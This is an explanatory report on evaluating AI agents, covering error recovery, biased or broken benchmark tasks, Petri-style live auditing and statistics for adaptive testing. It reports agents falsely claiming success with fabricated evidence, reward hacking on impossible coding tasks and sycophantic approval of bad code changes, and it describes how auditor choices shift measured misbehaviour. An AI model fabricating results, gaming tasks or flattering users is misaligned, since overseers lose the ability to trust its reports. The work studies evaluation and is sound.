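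Some corrections didn't last. In 84 function-calling runs with a plan, the agent corrected the error, but in 13 of these it later undid the correction. In a separate test, the researchers' software corrected the error before the agent continued, but the agent still undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs. In AppWorld, four of the 25 corrections made with a plan damaged other data.

### When is it too late?

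Zhao and colleagues looked for the point after which an agent can no longer recover from an error. A language model drafted labels for each recorded run, and two people checked and finalised them. The study included no experiment on the agents. The seven models in the study all date from 2025.

The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the point after which the agent never recovered came at a median of step 12. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In one run, an agent's command to enter a project's folder failed without a message at step 2. The agent built a whole website in the wrong folder and found out only at step 23.

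The typical window for recovery was even shorter than these figures suggest. In half of the failed runs, the agent had at most one step between the decisive error and the point of no recovery, although in 239 runs it had more than ten. The researchers identified the point of no recovery in hindsight, as the step after which they saw no correct repair, so another attempt from the same point might have succeeded.

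Dokme and colleagues have stronger evidence because they tested whether a repair existed. They examined 30 function-calling runs state by state and found that 14 of the errors were still fixable at the end of the run. For another nine, they could identify when repair became impossible, and each time this happened at the faulty action itself. An agent can only prevent such errors, so a test of recovery shouldn't count them against it.

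Only 18% of the coding agents' failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In 24%, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In others, it repeated the same approach or ran checks that couldn't change the result. Agents falsely claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of the failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery.

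Visible signs of trouble were about equally common in successful and failed runs, at 74% and 72%. Agents responded to at least one such sign before the point of no recovery in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The 37% figure may make it seem that agents ignored signs more often than they did, because in many failed runs the first visible sign appeared only after that point.

### Changing the help or the delay after each result

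None of the experiments on recovery was adaptive, because they all used preset faults, delays or levels of help. An examiner could use the same materials adaptively, as in the following invented example.

Suppose an agent charges an expense claim to the wrong budget and later approves other claims based on that budget's balance. The examiner has a checkpoint from just after the mistake, and a repair is known to exist. The examiner runs the agent 20 times under one condition, then uses the result to choose the next condition, which also gets 20 runs.

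| Restart point | Help | Repaired runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the mistake | None | 3 |
| Just after the mistake | Repair plan | 16 |
| Just after the mistake | Location of the wrong action | 15 |
| Just after the mistake | Notice that something is wrong | 4 |
| Ten steps later | Location of the wrong action | 6 |
| Ten steps later | Location, with the original screen shown again | 14 |

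The examiner tries the plan second because, if the plan fails, weaker help is unlikely to work. The examiner could then skip the weaker help and give the agent the exact corrective actions. When Dokme and colleagues gave these actions to 18 function-calling checkpoints, corrections rose by another 14.4 percentage points over the plan. In the invented example, the plan works, so the examiner removes parts of it until the agent fails again. The agent can choose and carry out the remedy once it knows which action was wrong, so its main trouble seems to be finding the error.

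The examiner then keeps the help fixed and increases the delay. The success rate falls, but with a longer delay more approvals depend on the wrong budget and the agent can no longer see the original screen, so either change could be the cause. Showing the screen again reverses most of the drop, which suggests that losing the screen matters more than the additional approvals. These six conditions take 120 runs, while testing four levels of help at six delays would take 480.

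This search relies on agents doing better with more help and worse after a longer delay, and neither is certain. In AppWorld, agents corrected 8 of 40 wrong values without help and 6 of 40 with a plan. In the desktop tests, GPT 5.5's completion rate went up and down as the delay increased. An examiner should therefore sometimes run a condition it expects to be uninformative.

If a hint helps an agent recover from an error, that suggests which ability the agent lacked but doesn't prove it. Naming the wrong action shows the agent where the error is, but it also implies that someone wants the action changed, and it repeats old information at the end of a long text, where the agent may use it more easily. The agent might be able to find errors but tend not to change finished work. To test this, the examiner could tell the agent that changes are welcome without saying where the error is.

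The examiner can also give the same kind of message about an action that was correct. If the agent changes that action too, it is following the hint without checking it. A repair plan is even harder to interpret because it combines a diagnosis, a remedy and advice about the user, and the agent could have lacked any of these.

### Does it matter whose error it is?

Hu and colleagues mainly had agents continue from their own errors, while most runs in SecondChance continued from another model's errors. Giving every agent the same errors makes the agents' scores comparable. When each agent starts from its own errors, it may score well only because those errors are easy to repair.

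This effect was large for one model in CUA-Recovery. Hu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on examples of recovery. Starting just after the earlier agent's mistake, it completed 16.6% of the tasks that Kimi-K3 had failed, 12.7% of those that EvoCUA-32B had failed and 4.7% of those that the original Qwen model had failed.

Recovering from another agent's error may require different abilities from recovering from one's own. An agent that misunderstands a refund policy will probably still misunderstand it after a restart, while another agent may see the mistake immediately. The models in Chen and colleagues' experiment were also less likely to correct false statements that seemed to be their own. A restarted agent usually receives the earlier steps as if they were its own, even when another model produced them. In that case, the agent may be reluctant to correct an error without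 sharing the misunderstanding that caused it.

The trained model completed more of Kimi-K3's failed tasks than Kimi-K3 did (16.6% compared with 11.6%), although it performed much worse from a clean start. This may be because an agent can repair another agent's errors more easily than its own, but the training on recovery could also explain it.

An evaluator could separate these explanations by having two agents each continue from their own errors and from each other's. Suppose agent A repairs 30% of its own errors and 50% of B's, while B repairs 35% of its own and 45% of A's. The average repair rate is 32.5% for the agents' own errors and 47.5% for each other's. Each agent and each set of errors counts once in both averages, so the 15-point gap can't come from one agent being better overall or one set of errors being easier. Tests on other agents' errors would then overestimate how well an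 agent recovers when it works alone, but they would still be appropriate for an agent whose job is to take over failed work.

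## Are the chosen tasks fair to every agent?

Tasks can favour some agents over others. A task written to expose one agent's weakness may be easy for another, and a task written by a model may suit agents that resemble that model. An agent may also repair another agent's errors more easily than its own. Some tasks are impossible for every agent because the verifier is wrong. Adaptive selection can make each of these problems worse.

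### Searching for failures finds broken tasks

Before OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers independently checked each of its 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, limited to the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

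In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description never mentions. For example, one set of tests loads a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair fails if it has no function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features beyond those in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

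OpenAI didn't audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so nobody knows how many of those are faulty. A task drawn at random from the whole bank has a 16.4% chance of being one of the 82 known faulty tasks, while a task drawn from those that o3 often failed has a more than 50% chance.

*UniCode* (Zheng, Lin et al., 2026) gives a formula for how faulty tasks affect an agent's score. If a share α of the tasks is faulty, and an agent passes a share p of the sound tasks and q of the faulty ones, its expected score is (1 − α)p + αq. With 6% faulty tasks, an agent that passes 80% of sound tasks and 50% of faulty ones scores 78.2%. If a search for failures raised the faulty share to 59%, the same agent would score about 62%.

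When the examiner selects tasks by difficulty, faulty tasks affect the scores of strong agents most. Under the Rasch model, a task that nearly every agent fails gets a very high difficulty, even if they fail because the task is faulty. The examiner then gives many such tasks to strong agents and few to weak ones, so the test can underestimate the best agents and hide the differences between them.

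As agents improve, verifier errors make up a larger share of their recorded failures, even when the verifier is fairly accurate. UniCode, a system by Zheng and colleagues, writes programming-contest problems and tests for them. In a trial on existing problems, its tests accepted 94.5% of correct solutions and rejected 86.0% of wrong ones. At those rates, if an agent solves half of its tasks, about 6% of its recorded failures are really correct solutions. If it solves 90%, that figure rises to 37%, because the agent fails less often but the tests still reject 5.5% of its correct solutions.

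Some agents can pass broken tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter from the software's release history. A broken task can therefore favour an agent that has seen the original code over one that is equally good at repairing software but hasn't.

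OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. This may be partly because some tests are too weak to catch an incomplete repair. Human reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and reviewers working with AI agents did so in 4.1%. Agents pass these tasks, so a search for failures would miss them.

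### Checking the task before blaming the agent

The usual safeguard is a solvability check, in which a person or another agent completes the task and the verifier must accept the result. This proves that a solution exists, but not that the verifier accepts other correct solutions. The `get_annotation` task would pass this check, because the original programmer's repair contains the function. To find verifiers that reject correct solutions, evaluators need several reference solutions from people or agents who haven't seen the tests or one another's work.

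UniCode applies this idea to problems that have no human solution. A language model writes a slow program that tries every possibility. Faster generated programs then have to match its answers on small inputs. For large inputs, where the slow program would take too long, UniCode takes the majority answer of the programs that passed. If there is no majority, another model chooses between the two most common answers, or the system discards the input.

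The tests accepted 86.7% of correct solutions, and comparing the fast programs with the slow one before the vote raised this to 93.8%. Without this comparison, several programs with the same mistake can outvote a correct one. Office work rarely allows such an exhaustive method, but two people could complete a task separately and compare the final records.

Adding tests to a verifier catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. In another trial by Zheng and colleagues, sets of 10 tests accepted 97.9% of correct solutions and caught 77.0% of wrong ones, while sets of 120 tests accepted 91.7% and caught 90.0%. Avoiding false rejections matters more for an examiner that builds its next task on each failure than for one that only reports an average.

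Tasks that every agent fails deserve another review even after these checks. Zheng and colleagues found that 9 of the 115 problems that all their models had failed were invalid. In a separate review of 113 problems, experts found about two invalid ones. The difference fits the expectation that problems every model fails are more often invalid, but with only about eleven invalid problems in total, it could still be chance.

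Past results can also help reviewers decide where to look. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong answer keys in seven benchmarks using the results of 114 models. If a question's key is wrong, stronger models tend to agree on the true answer and lose the point, while weaker models sometimes match the key by accident. To detect this pattern, Land and Bikel use

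P(match with the key) = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − β)),

where c is the chance for a very weak model and d is the chance for a very strong one. They fit each question twice. With d set to 1, the chance of matching the key rises with ability, and with d set to 0, it falls. A question is suspicious if the second version fits better.

Among the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong answer key. That figure relies on GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. The method itself flags questions where strong models disagree with the key, so the test isn't fully independent. A simpler method, which ranks questions by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%.

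This method is likely to be less useful for agent tasks. Few agent benchmarks have results from 114 systems, and when Land and Bikel used only seven models, precision among the top 100 questions fell from 98% to 71%. Broken agent tasks may also leave a different pattern in the results. A test that requires a function name the task never mentions fails weak and strong agents alike, just as a sound but very hard task would. Land and Bikel use their score to choose questions for review, not to prove that an answer key is wrong.

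After the review, the examiner needs to be able to mark a run "invalid" as well as pass or fail. An invalid run shouldn't count towards the score or affect the choice of the next task, and CUA-SEE already excludes such runs from its boundary estimates. But reviewing only the failures can bias the pass rate upward. Suppose an agent passes 12 of 20 tasks, and reviewers find that three of the eight failures came from broken tasks. Removing these raises the pass rate from 60% to 71%. If the reviewers also checked the passes and found two tasks with tests too weak to catch incomplete work, removing those as well would lower the rate to 67% (10 of 15).

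### Tasks aimed at one agent

A sound task can still be unfair in a comparison. Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four sets of questions about logical inference and common sense. Each model in turn served as the adversary, the model against which they selected the questions.

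The adversary converted every question into a list of numbers, its internal representation of the text. Phang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to answer the questions from these numbers, removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated the process with new classifiers. All 18 models, trained separately from the adversaries, then answered the remaining questions.

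Stronger adversaries generally left questions that were harder for every model. On one set, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before selection. After selection against the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to another. This doesn't prove that the questions were biased, because scores between 35% and 45% are close enough for a few answers to change a model's rank. A clearer sign of bias is that nearly every model fell several places when the adversary shared its base model, and none rose. The few that didn't fall were among the weakest and had little or no room to drop.

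In two of the sets, five people had labelled each question, and they also agreed less often on the questions selected by stronger adversaries. Some of these questions may be mislabelled, and others may be ambiguous or just difficult. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several adversaries to reduce the penalty for any one model, but point out that this wouldn't solve the problem of disputed questions, which every adversary tended to select.

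There were similar signs when people wrote questions to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on questions written to fool it, while most other models scored close to chance. Only two of the 18 models had been targeted this way, so this evidence is much weaker.

Wang and colleagues' desktop tests suggest that the penalty can be small when several agents shape the tasks, since the two agents that didn't shape them lost about as many points as the three that did. But two agents are a small comparison group, and one of them was built on GPT-5.5, which had written the tasks.

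### Anchor tasks and cross-testing

When agents share no probes, one agent may score lower only because its probes were harder. The Rasch model can't distinguish harder probes from lower ability, because adding the same number to an agent's ability and to the difficulty of all its probes leaves every prediction unchanged.

Agents that receive different probes can be compared if they all also attempt some of the same tasks, called anchors. Suppose agents A and B each pass half of their own probes, but A passes 73% of anchors of difficulty 0 and B passes 50%. A's ability is then about 1 and B's about 0, so A's probes were about one unit harder than B's.

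Evaluators need to choose the anchors before they see either agent's results, check them for faults and keep them private. The anchors should also cover the same kinds of work as the probes. If they include no scheduling tasks, for example, evaluators can't use them to tell whether A's scheduling probes are harder than B's. Changing the scaffold can also distort the comparison if it makes some anchors easier but not others.

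In cross-testing, which doesn't need a shared difficulty scale, the evaluator gives every agent the tasks built against it and those built against each of the other agents, as in this invented example.

| Agent | Pass rate on tasks built against A | Pass rate on tasks built against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 45% |

B would lead by 10 points if each agent took only the tasks built against it, and by 20 if both took only the tasks built against A. Across both sets, A leads by 5. The agents average 35% on tasks built against them and 60% on tasks built against the other, so being the target lowers an agent's score by about 25 points on average.

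The average is fair only if each agent is the target equally often. Suppose a third agent, C, uses the same model as A and contributes its own set of tasks. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that A and C would each lose points on both of their sets, while B would lose points only on its own. To correct for this, the evaluator could give the sets from A and C half the weight of B's. A newcomer that takes only the existing tasks has an advantage, because none of them target it. Cross-testing also requires many more runs. Ten agents with 50 tasks each would need 5,000, compared with 500 if each took only its own tasks.

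### When a model writes the tasks

The examiner can influence the results even if it has never seen the agents' failures. For example, a model that writes tasks may tend to use wording or methods that it handles well, which would help agents built on the same model.

Zheng and colleagues checked UniCode for this generator bias. UniCode isn't adaptive, because it changes existing problems in preset ways whatever the tested model does. o4-mini wrote its main set of problems, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write another 104 problems and gave them to six models. The six models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.984, and the models ranked in the same order on both.

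The check used only six models, so the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.86 to 0.998. The models also ranged from very weak to very strong, which produces a high correlation even if one has an unfair advantage. For example, adding ten points to DeepSeek-R1's score on its own problems would move it past o4-mini into second place, but the correlation would still be about 0.96.

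The two authors' own scores are a more direct test.

| Model | Problems by o4-mini | Problems by DeepSeek-R1 | Human-written problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 66.9% | 70.2% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.6% | 61.6% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini | 55.1% | 51.0% | 63.0% |

These results show almost no self-preference when treated as a cross-test. The two agents that wrote the problems average 64.3% on their own and 63.4% on each other's. But a pass rate based on 104 problems is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, so a moderate bias could go unnoticed.

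A model related to the one that wrote the problems may also benefit. DeepSeek-R1 leads o3-mini by about 10 points both on its own problems and on human-written ones, but by only 1.5 points on problems written by o4-mini. Those problems may favour o3-mini because it is also an OpenAI model, or the smaller lead could be chance. Zheng and colleagues also built a set with problems from five authors, on which DeepSeek-R1 led by 4.4 points. Using several authors reduces each one's influence, although authors trained on similar data may share biases.

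An examiner that talks to the model can also reveal the answer. To find out whether three models remembered tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, tests and original fix. GPT-5 then questioned the models for up to 15 turns, changing its approach after each reply. A second judge model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much of the fix.

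### An auditor that builds the test as it goes

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, gives the examiner much more freedom. The evaluator writes a short instruction, such as "find out whether a coding agent cheats when it can't complete a task." An auditor model invents a situation and plays every part except that of the tested model, called the target. It writes the user's messages, creates tools and makes up their results. It can also return the conversation to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

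Petri is adaptive because the auditor chooses its next step based on the target's last action. Two targets may therefore face very different tests, even when they start from the same instruction. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how much the auditor's information affects the results. They had GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 audit two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, in coding work. Some auditors received no extra material. Others could browse a real software project, or the abstract of a related benchmark and transcripts of the target's behaviour on it.

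The largest effects were on reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task. Each score in the table is an average over about 20 audits, on a scale from 1 to 10. Three judge models scored every audit.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Software project | Transcripts and abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
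| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

The target, Grok 4.5, could appear almost free of reward hacking or highly prone to it, depending on which auditor tested it and what material the auditor was given. The transcripts were meant to help the auditor learn the target's habits, but scores rose nearly as much when Slater and colleagues supplied only the benchmark's abstract. The auditor had probably learned how to set up an impossible task rather than the target's particular habits.

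The software project may have lowered the scores by limiting the auditor to a less suitable situation, or the targets may have behaved better because the work seemed more realistic. When Slater and colleagues used another team's description of reward hacking and a library of projects, the scores again fell for three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer had an effect.

The added material had no consistent effect on sycophancy, which here meant supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. But it could change which target looked worse. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and no extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4. With the software project, they scored 4.1 and 5.0. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but the effect of the material varied across the four pairs more than chance would explain.

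Without the software project, safety filters blocked the auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from testing whether targets follow harmful instructions, so Slater and colleagues left its results on that behaviour out of their analysis. Counting the blocked audits as clean results would have credited the targets with good behaviour that hadn't been tested.

### Which comparisons are fair?

A design that finds one agent's weaknesses well may be unsuitable for ranking that agent against another. The table assumes that evaluators have already removed faulty tasks.

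| Design | Comparing different agents | Comparing versions of one agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same tasks for all, chosen without using their results | Fair | Fair |
| Different tasks from a calibrated pool | Fair on the ability scale, if the calibration suits both agents | Fair under the same condition |
| The same tasks for all, built from one agent's failures | Unfair to that agent and its relatives | Unfair to the version that failed |
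| Separate probes for each agent | Neither raw scores nor boundaries are safely comparable | The same problem, if each version gets new probes |
| Separate probes with shared anchors | Fair for the abilities that the anchors cover | Fair if the anchors stay the same |
| Cross-testing | Fair if each agent or model family is the target equally often | Fair if each version is the target equally often |
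| A live auditor such as Petri | Limited to the auditors, materials and judges used | Limited in the same way |

Developers often test a new version of an agent on the tasks that the old version failed. This helps check whether particular faults are gone, but it exaggerates overall progress. The old version's score on those tasks is zero because they were chosen from its failures, and it would probably pass some of them on another attempt. Running both versions again removes the part of the gap due to bad luck, but the tasks still target the old version's weaknesses. A set of anchors can show whether the new version has become worse at something the old one did well.

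An evaluator using a live auditor should at least give every target the same auditor, with the same instructions and materials, and the same judges. In Slater and colleagues' sycophancy audits, the apparent order of two targets reversed between comparisons that each met this condition. A ranking is therefore more convincing if it holds across several auditors and kinds of material. A single transcript can still show that an agent can take a harmful action in a particular situation, even if the audit can't establish whether another agent is safer.

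## What can be inferred when earlier results chose the tasks?

A score can be misleading if earlier results determined which tasks the agent received, even if the tasks are sound and favour no agent. Suppose a pool has 80 easy tasks, which an agent passes 95% of the time, and 20 hard ones, which it passes 30% of the time. Its true score on the pool is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30%, or 82%. An examiner looking for the agent's limits uses 30 of 40 runs on the hard tasks, repeating some of them, and the other ten on easy tasks. The agent's raw pass rate is then about 46%.

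The evaluator can correct this by weighting each group by its share of the pool. Pass rates of 95% and 30%, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, give 82% again.

Group weights don't help if the results also affect how testing proceeds within a group. Suppose the examiner tries a task that the agent passes half the time, moves on after a pass, and tries once more after a failure. Half the time, the recorded pass rate for that task is 100%. The rest of the time, it is equally likely to be 50% or 0%, which averages 25%. The recorded rate therefore averages 62.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

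### Weighting results by their chance of selection

A more general correction requires the examiner to choose tasks at random. Before each run, the examiner gives every task in the pool a probability, draws one task and records its probability q. If the pool has N tasks, a pass counts as 1/(Nq) and a failure as 0. The average of these values over all runs estimates the score on the full pool. Tasks with a high probability come up more often but count for less, and on average the two effects cancel exactly. The examiner may change the probabilities after every result, as long as they depend only on earlier results and no task's probability is zero.

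In the example, a random draw that favours hard tasks to the same degree selects each hard task with probability 3.75% and each easy task with probability 0.3125%. A pass then counts as 0.27 on a hard task and 3.2 on an easy one. The expected result of a run is 0.75 × 0.30 × 0.27 + 0.25 × 0.95 × 3.2, which is again 82%.

The estimate is right on average but very unstable. With 40 runs, each pass on an easy task adds eight percentage points to the estimate. The lottery draws ten easy tasks on average, but if it draws 13 and the agent passes them all, the estimate is over 100%.

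Predictions make the estimate much steadier. Suppose earlier agents' results suggest that this agent will pass 90% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, for a full score of 80%. The evaluator starts from that figure and applies the weights only to the differences between the actual results and the predictions. These weighted differences average +2 points, which raises the estimate to 82% to correct for the errors in both predictions.

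| Choice of the 40 tasks | Scoring | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Raw pass rate | 82% | 6.1 points |
| 30 hard, 10 easy | Raw pass rate | 46% | 6.5 points |
| 30 hard, 10 easy | Group weights | 82% | 5.8 points |
| Lottery favouring hard tasks | Selection weights | 82% | 21 points |
| Lottery favouring hard tasks | Predictions, with weighted corrections | 82% | 5.9 points |

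Even the best of these corrections is hardly more precise than random sampling, because the examiner used too many runs on a fifth of the pool. Giving 26 runs to easy tasks and 14 to hard ones, with group weights, would reduce the standard error to 4.2 points.

Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and warn that uneven weights make estimates more variable. One adaptive method in their survey, FAQ-PAI, uses a lottery with predictions. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, developed it for large question banks. FAQ-PAI uses earlier models' results to predict a new model's chance p of answering each question correctly, and updates the predictions after every answer. It draws each question with probability mostly proportional to √(p(1 − p)). In the example above,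 this would give the hard tasks about 14 of 40 runs. Early in the test, the method also favours questions whose answers give the most information about the new model.

By default, FAQ-PAI divides 5% of the selection probability equally among all questions. Compared with uniform random sampling, each question therefore has at least a twentieth of the chance of being chosen, and its result can count at most 20 times as much.

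Wu and colleagues tested FAQ-PAI by replaying the recorded answers of about 2,200 newer models on two banks, one of about 12,000 questions and one of about 9,500. The predictions were based on the results of about 2,200 older models. When those results were complete, FAQ-PAI was as precise as a random sample four to five times as large, and as precise as the strongest alternative using 1.8 to 2.4 times as many questions. Its 95% intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time. When only 0.1% of the older results were available, FAQ-PAI kept a small advantage at most test lengths.

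Much of the gain comes from the predictions. An older method, which goes through the questions in a fixed order and decides only whether to ask each one, matched or beat FAQ-PAI on longer tests when it used the same predictions.

Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, but they can make its interval unreliable. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested a revised version, which never draws the same item twice, on 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. When 2.5% of the transactions had been checked, only 64.6% of its 95% intervals contained the true share of fraud, compared with 92.1% for random sampling. The prediction model had given 39 of the frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the lottery seldom drew them. A sample without them gives too low an estimate of fraud. Its interval is also too narrow, because those few results would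 have shown how uncertain the estimate was. Wu and colleagues suspect that missing these frauds caused the low coverage, even though every transaction had at least half the chance of being drawn that it would have had under random sampling.

An evaluator could have the same problem when estimating how often an agent makes a rare but serious error. The intervals may also be unreliable for small banks, because they rely on an approximation that needs many results. Running a quarter of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives only 22 results. The method suits any bank with pass-or-fail results, but the experiments tested it on recorded answers to questions, not on agent runs.

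Selection weights can't correct a test that always picks the most informative task, because every other task then has zero probability of being chosen. Ability estimates from such tests depend on the statistical model being right. Tasks that an examiner writes during the test have no selection probabilities, because the examiner doesn't draw them from a complete list. Their pass rate therefore doesn't estimate a score on any wider set of tasks.

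### How many tries did a failure take?

An examiner who searches for failures often reports only that one was found. How much this reveals depends on the number of tries. If an agent fails 10% of the time, 22 independent tries have about a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, since 1 − 0.9^22 is about 0.90. If it fails 1% of the time, reaching the same chance takes about 230 tries.

If readers don't know how many tasks the examiner tried, the safer of two agents can look worse. Suppose agent A fails 2% of the time and the examiner tries 230 tasks, while agent B fails 5% of the time and the examiner tries 20. The examiner will find at least one failure in A 99% of the time and none in B 36% of the time.

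The number of tries also matters when a search finds no failures. After 22 independent tries without a failure, a failure rate as high as 12.7% is compatible with the results at the usual 95% level. After 230 such tries, the upper limit is 1.3%.

The count of tries should include every run, even those on tasks that the examiner later rewrote or discarded. If an auditor such as Petri returns to an earlier point in a conversation and tries something else, that counts as another try. In an adaptive search, each try builds on earlier ones, so the count measures effort and can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If an examiner finds five failures in 22 increasingly targeted tasks, the agent doesn't necessarily fail 23% of ordinary tasks. The result is easier to interpret if the same examiner makes the same number of tries on another agent.

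A reported failure also needs new runs, because the examiner picked the original run for having failed. If the agent fails the same task in 18 of 20 new runs, it has a persistent problem with that task, but if it fails in only 1 of 20, the failure may be rare. The failure rate should exclude the original run.

### Stopping when the result looks settled

An evaluator who plans 100 runs for each of two agents may want to stop after 30 if one is clearly ahead. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid for this, because its 5% error rate applies to a single look after a number of runs chosen in advance. If the two agents are equally good, an evaluator who looks after each of five equal batches has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference at some point. In a leaderboard simulation in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), checking an ordinary interval continually and stopping at the first favourable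 result produced false claims 61% of the time.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every run, stop at any time and for any reason, and report the latest interval.

*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) explains the mathematics behind such methods, which works like a series of fair bets. Suppose an evaluator wants to test the claim that an agent passes only half of its tasks, and suspects that the true rate is 80%. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 after each pass and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 after each failure. If the claim is true, the stake stays the same on average, since 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 5%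 chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes seven passes in a row, or nine passes and one failure. Testing every possible pass rate in a similar way, and keeping those not yet rejected, gives a confidence sequence.

The freedom to stop at any time makes the intervals wider. Li and colleagues' main sequence is at best about 1.5 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval after the same number of runs, so reaching a given precision takes about 2.4 times as many runs. The evaluator gains from being able to stop early only if the difference between agents turns out to be large or if the evaluator can't tell beforehand how many runs the test needs.

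Reducing random variation in the results can more than make up for this. AV-AIVAT does so for two-player poker, where the luck of the cards hides most of the difference in skill. After each card, it compares the estimated value of the agent's position with the average over all the cards that could have been dealt, and subtracts the difference from the agent's winnings. It does the same for the agent's own random choices. These corrections average to zero, so they reduce the effect of luck without favouring either side. The model that estimates the values can learn during the evaluation, but only from earlier hands, because a hand that influenced its own correction could bias the result.

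On 71,439 hands played by 15 configurations of language-model agents, the corrections reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. Estimating an agent's average winnings to within one big blind (the larger forced bet in a hand) took a median of 74 times as many hands without the corrections as with them.

The factor of 74 applies to a sequence whose guarantee holds only approximately, for long runs of results. With a second sequence, whose guarantee can be exact, uncorrected results needed only 1.37 times as many hands. The second sequence must allow for the largest possible win or loss, B, so after t hands its intervals can never be narrower than ±4B ln(2/0.05)/t. If a hand could win or lose up to 200 big blinds, a precision of one big blind would take at least 2,951 hands, however little the results varied. Pass-or-fail results have a much smaller range, so the same limit requires only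 148 runs for a precision of five percentage points. More runs than that are usually needed anyway because of the ordinary variation in results.

AV-AIVAT assumes a fixed agent and fixed opponents, so the average it estimates stays the same from hand to hand. It provides a rule for when to stop testing but not for choosing the next task. If an examiner makes tasks harder after each pass, the expected result changes from run to run, so a confidence sequence for the raw pass rate has no fixed value to estimate.

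Choosing tasks at random with recorded probabilities could restore a fixed value to estimate, because the expected value of each weighted result is the full score. But large weights would make an exact interval very wide. Wu and colleagues calculate that one simple exact method, with FAQ-PAI's default settings and 1,200 questions, would give an interval of ±157 percentage points. FAQ-PAI's own approximate interval is far narrower, but it requires the number of questions to be set in advance, so watching the interval and stopping early would invalidate it.

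Other people can check an early stop only if they have a complete record, whatever the stopping rule. Li and colleagues recommend publishing every corrected result up to the stopping point, along with the stopping rule, the confidence level and the settings. Ling and colleagues ask for complete logs of each model's path through the test, because these paths differ in an adaptive test.

### Many comparisons at once

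A stopping rule that works for comparing two agents may not work for ranking many. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) rank language models on tasks such as summarising and translating, where answers are scored between 0 and 1 rather than pass or fail. Their method keeps the Rasch formula for the expected score but lets actual scores vary around it, most widely when the expected score is one half. The same model could fit partial credit for agents.

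The method tests several models side by side and looks at neighbours in the current ranking. From their ability estimates and standard errors, it calculates the probability that one model is better:

P(θ₁ > θ₂) = Φ((θ₁ − θ₂)/√(SE₁² + SE₂²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard errors into a probability under the normal distribution. If two estimates are 0.5 apart and each has a standard error of 0.2, the probability is 96%. The rule requires 97.5%, so testing continues, usually with the cheaper of the two models. It ends when every pair of neighbours has passed the threshold or the budget runs out, and the method can report any remaining close pairs as ties.

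In tests with four new models at a time, the method used 2% of the questions and put about 87.5% of all pairs of models in the right order. Among pairs with a confident ranking, 99% were in the right order. The 2% excludes the work of calibrating the questions, which is more than the method saves until about 70 models have been evaluated.

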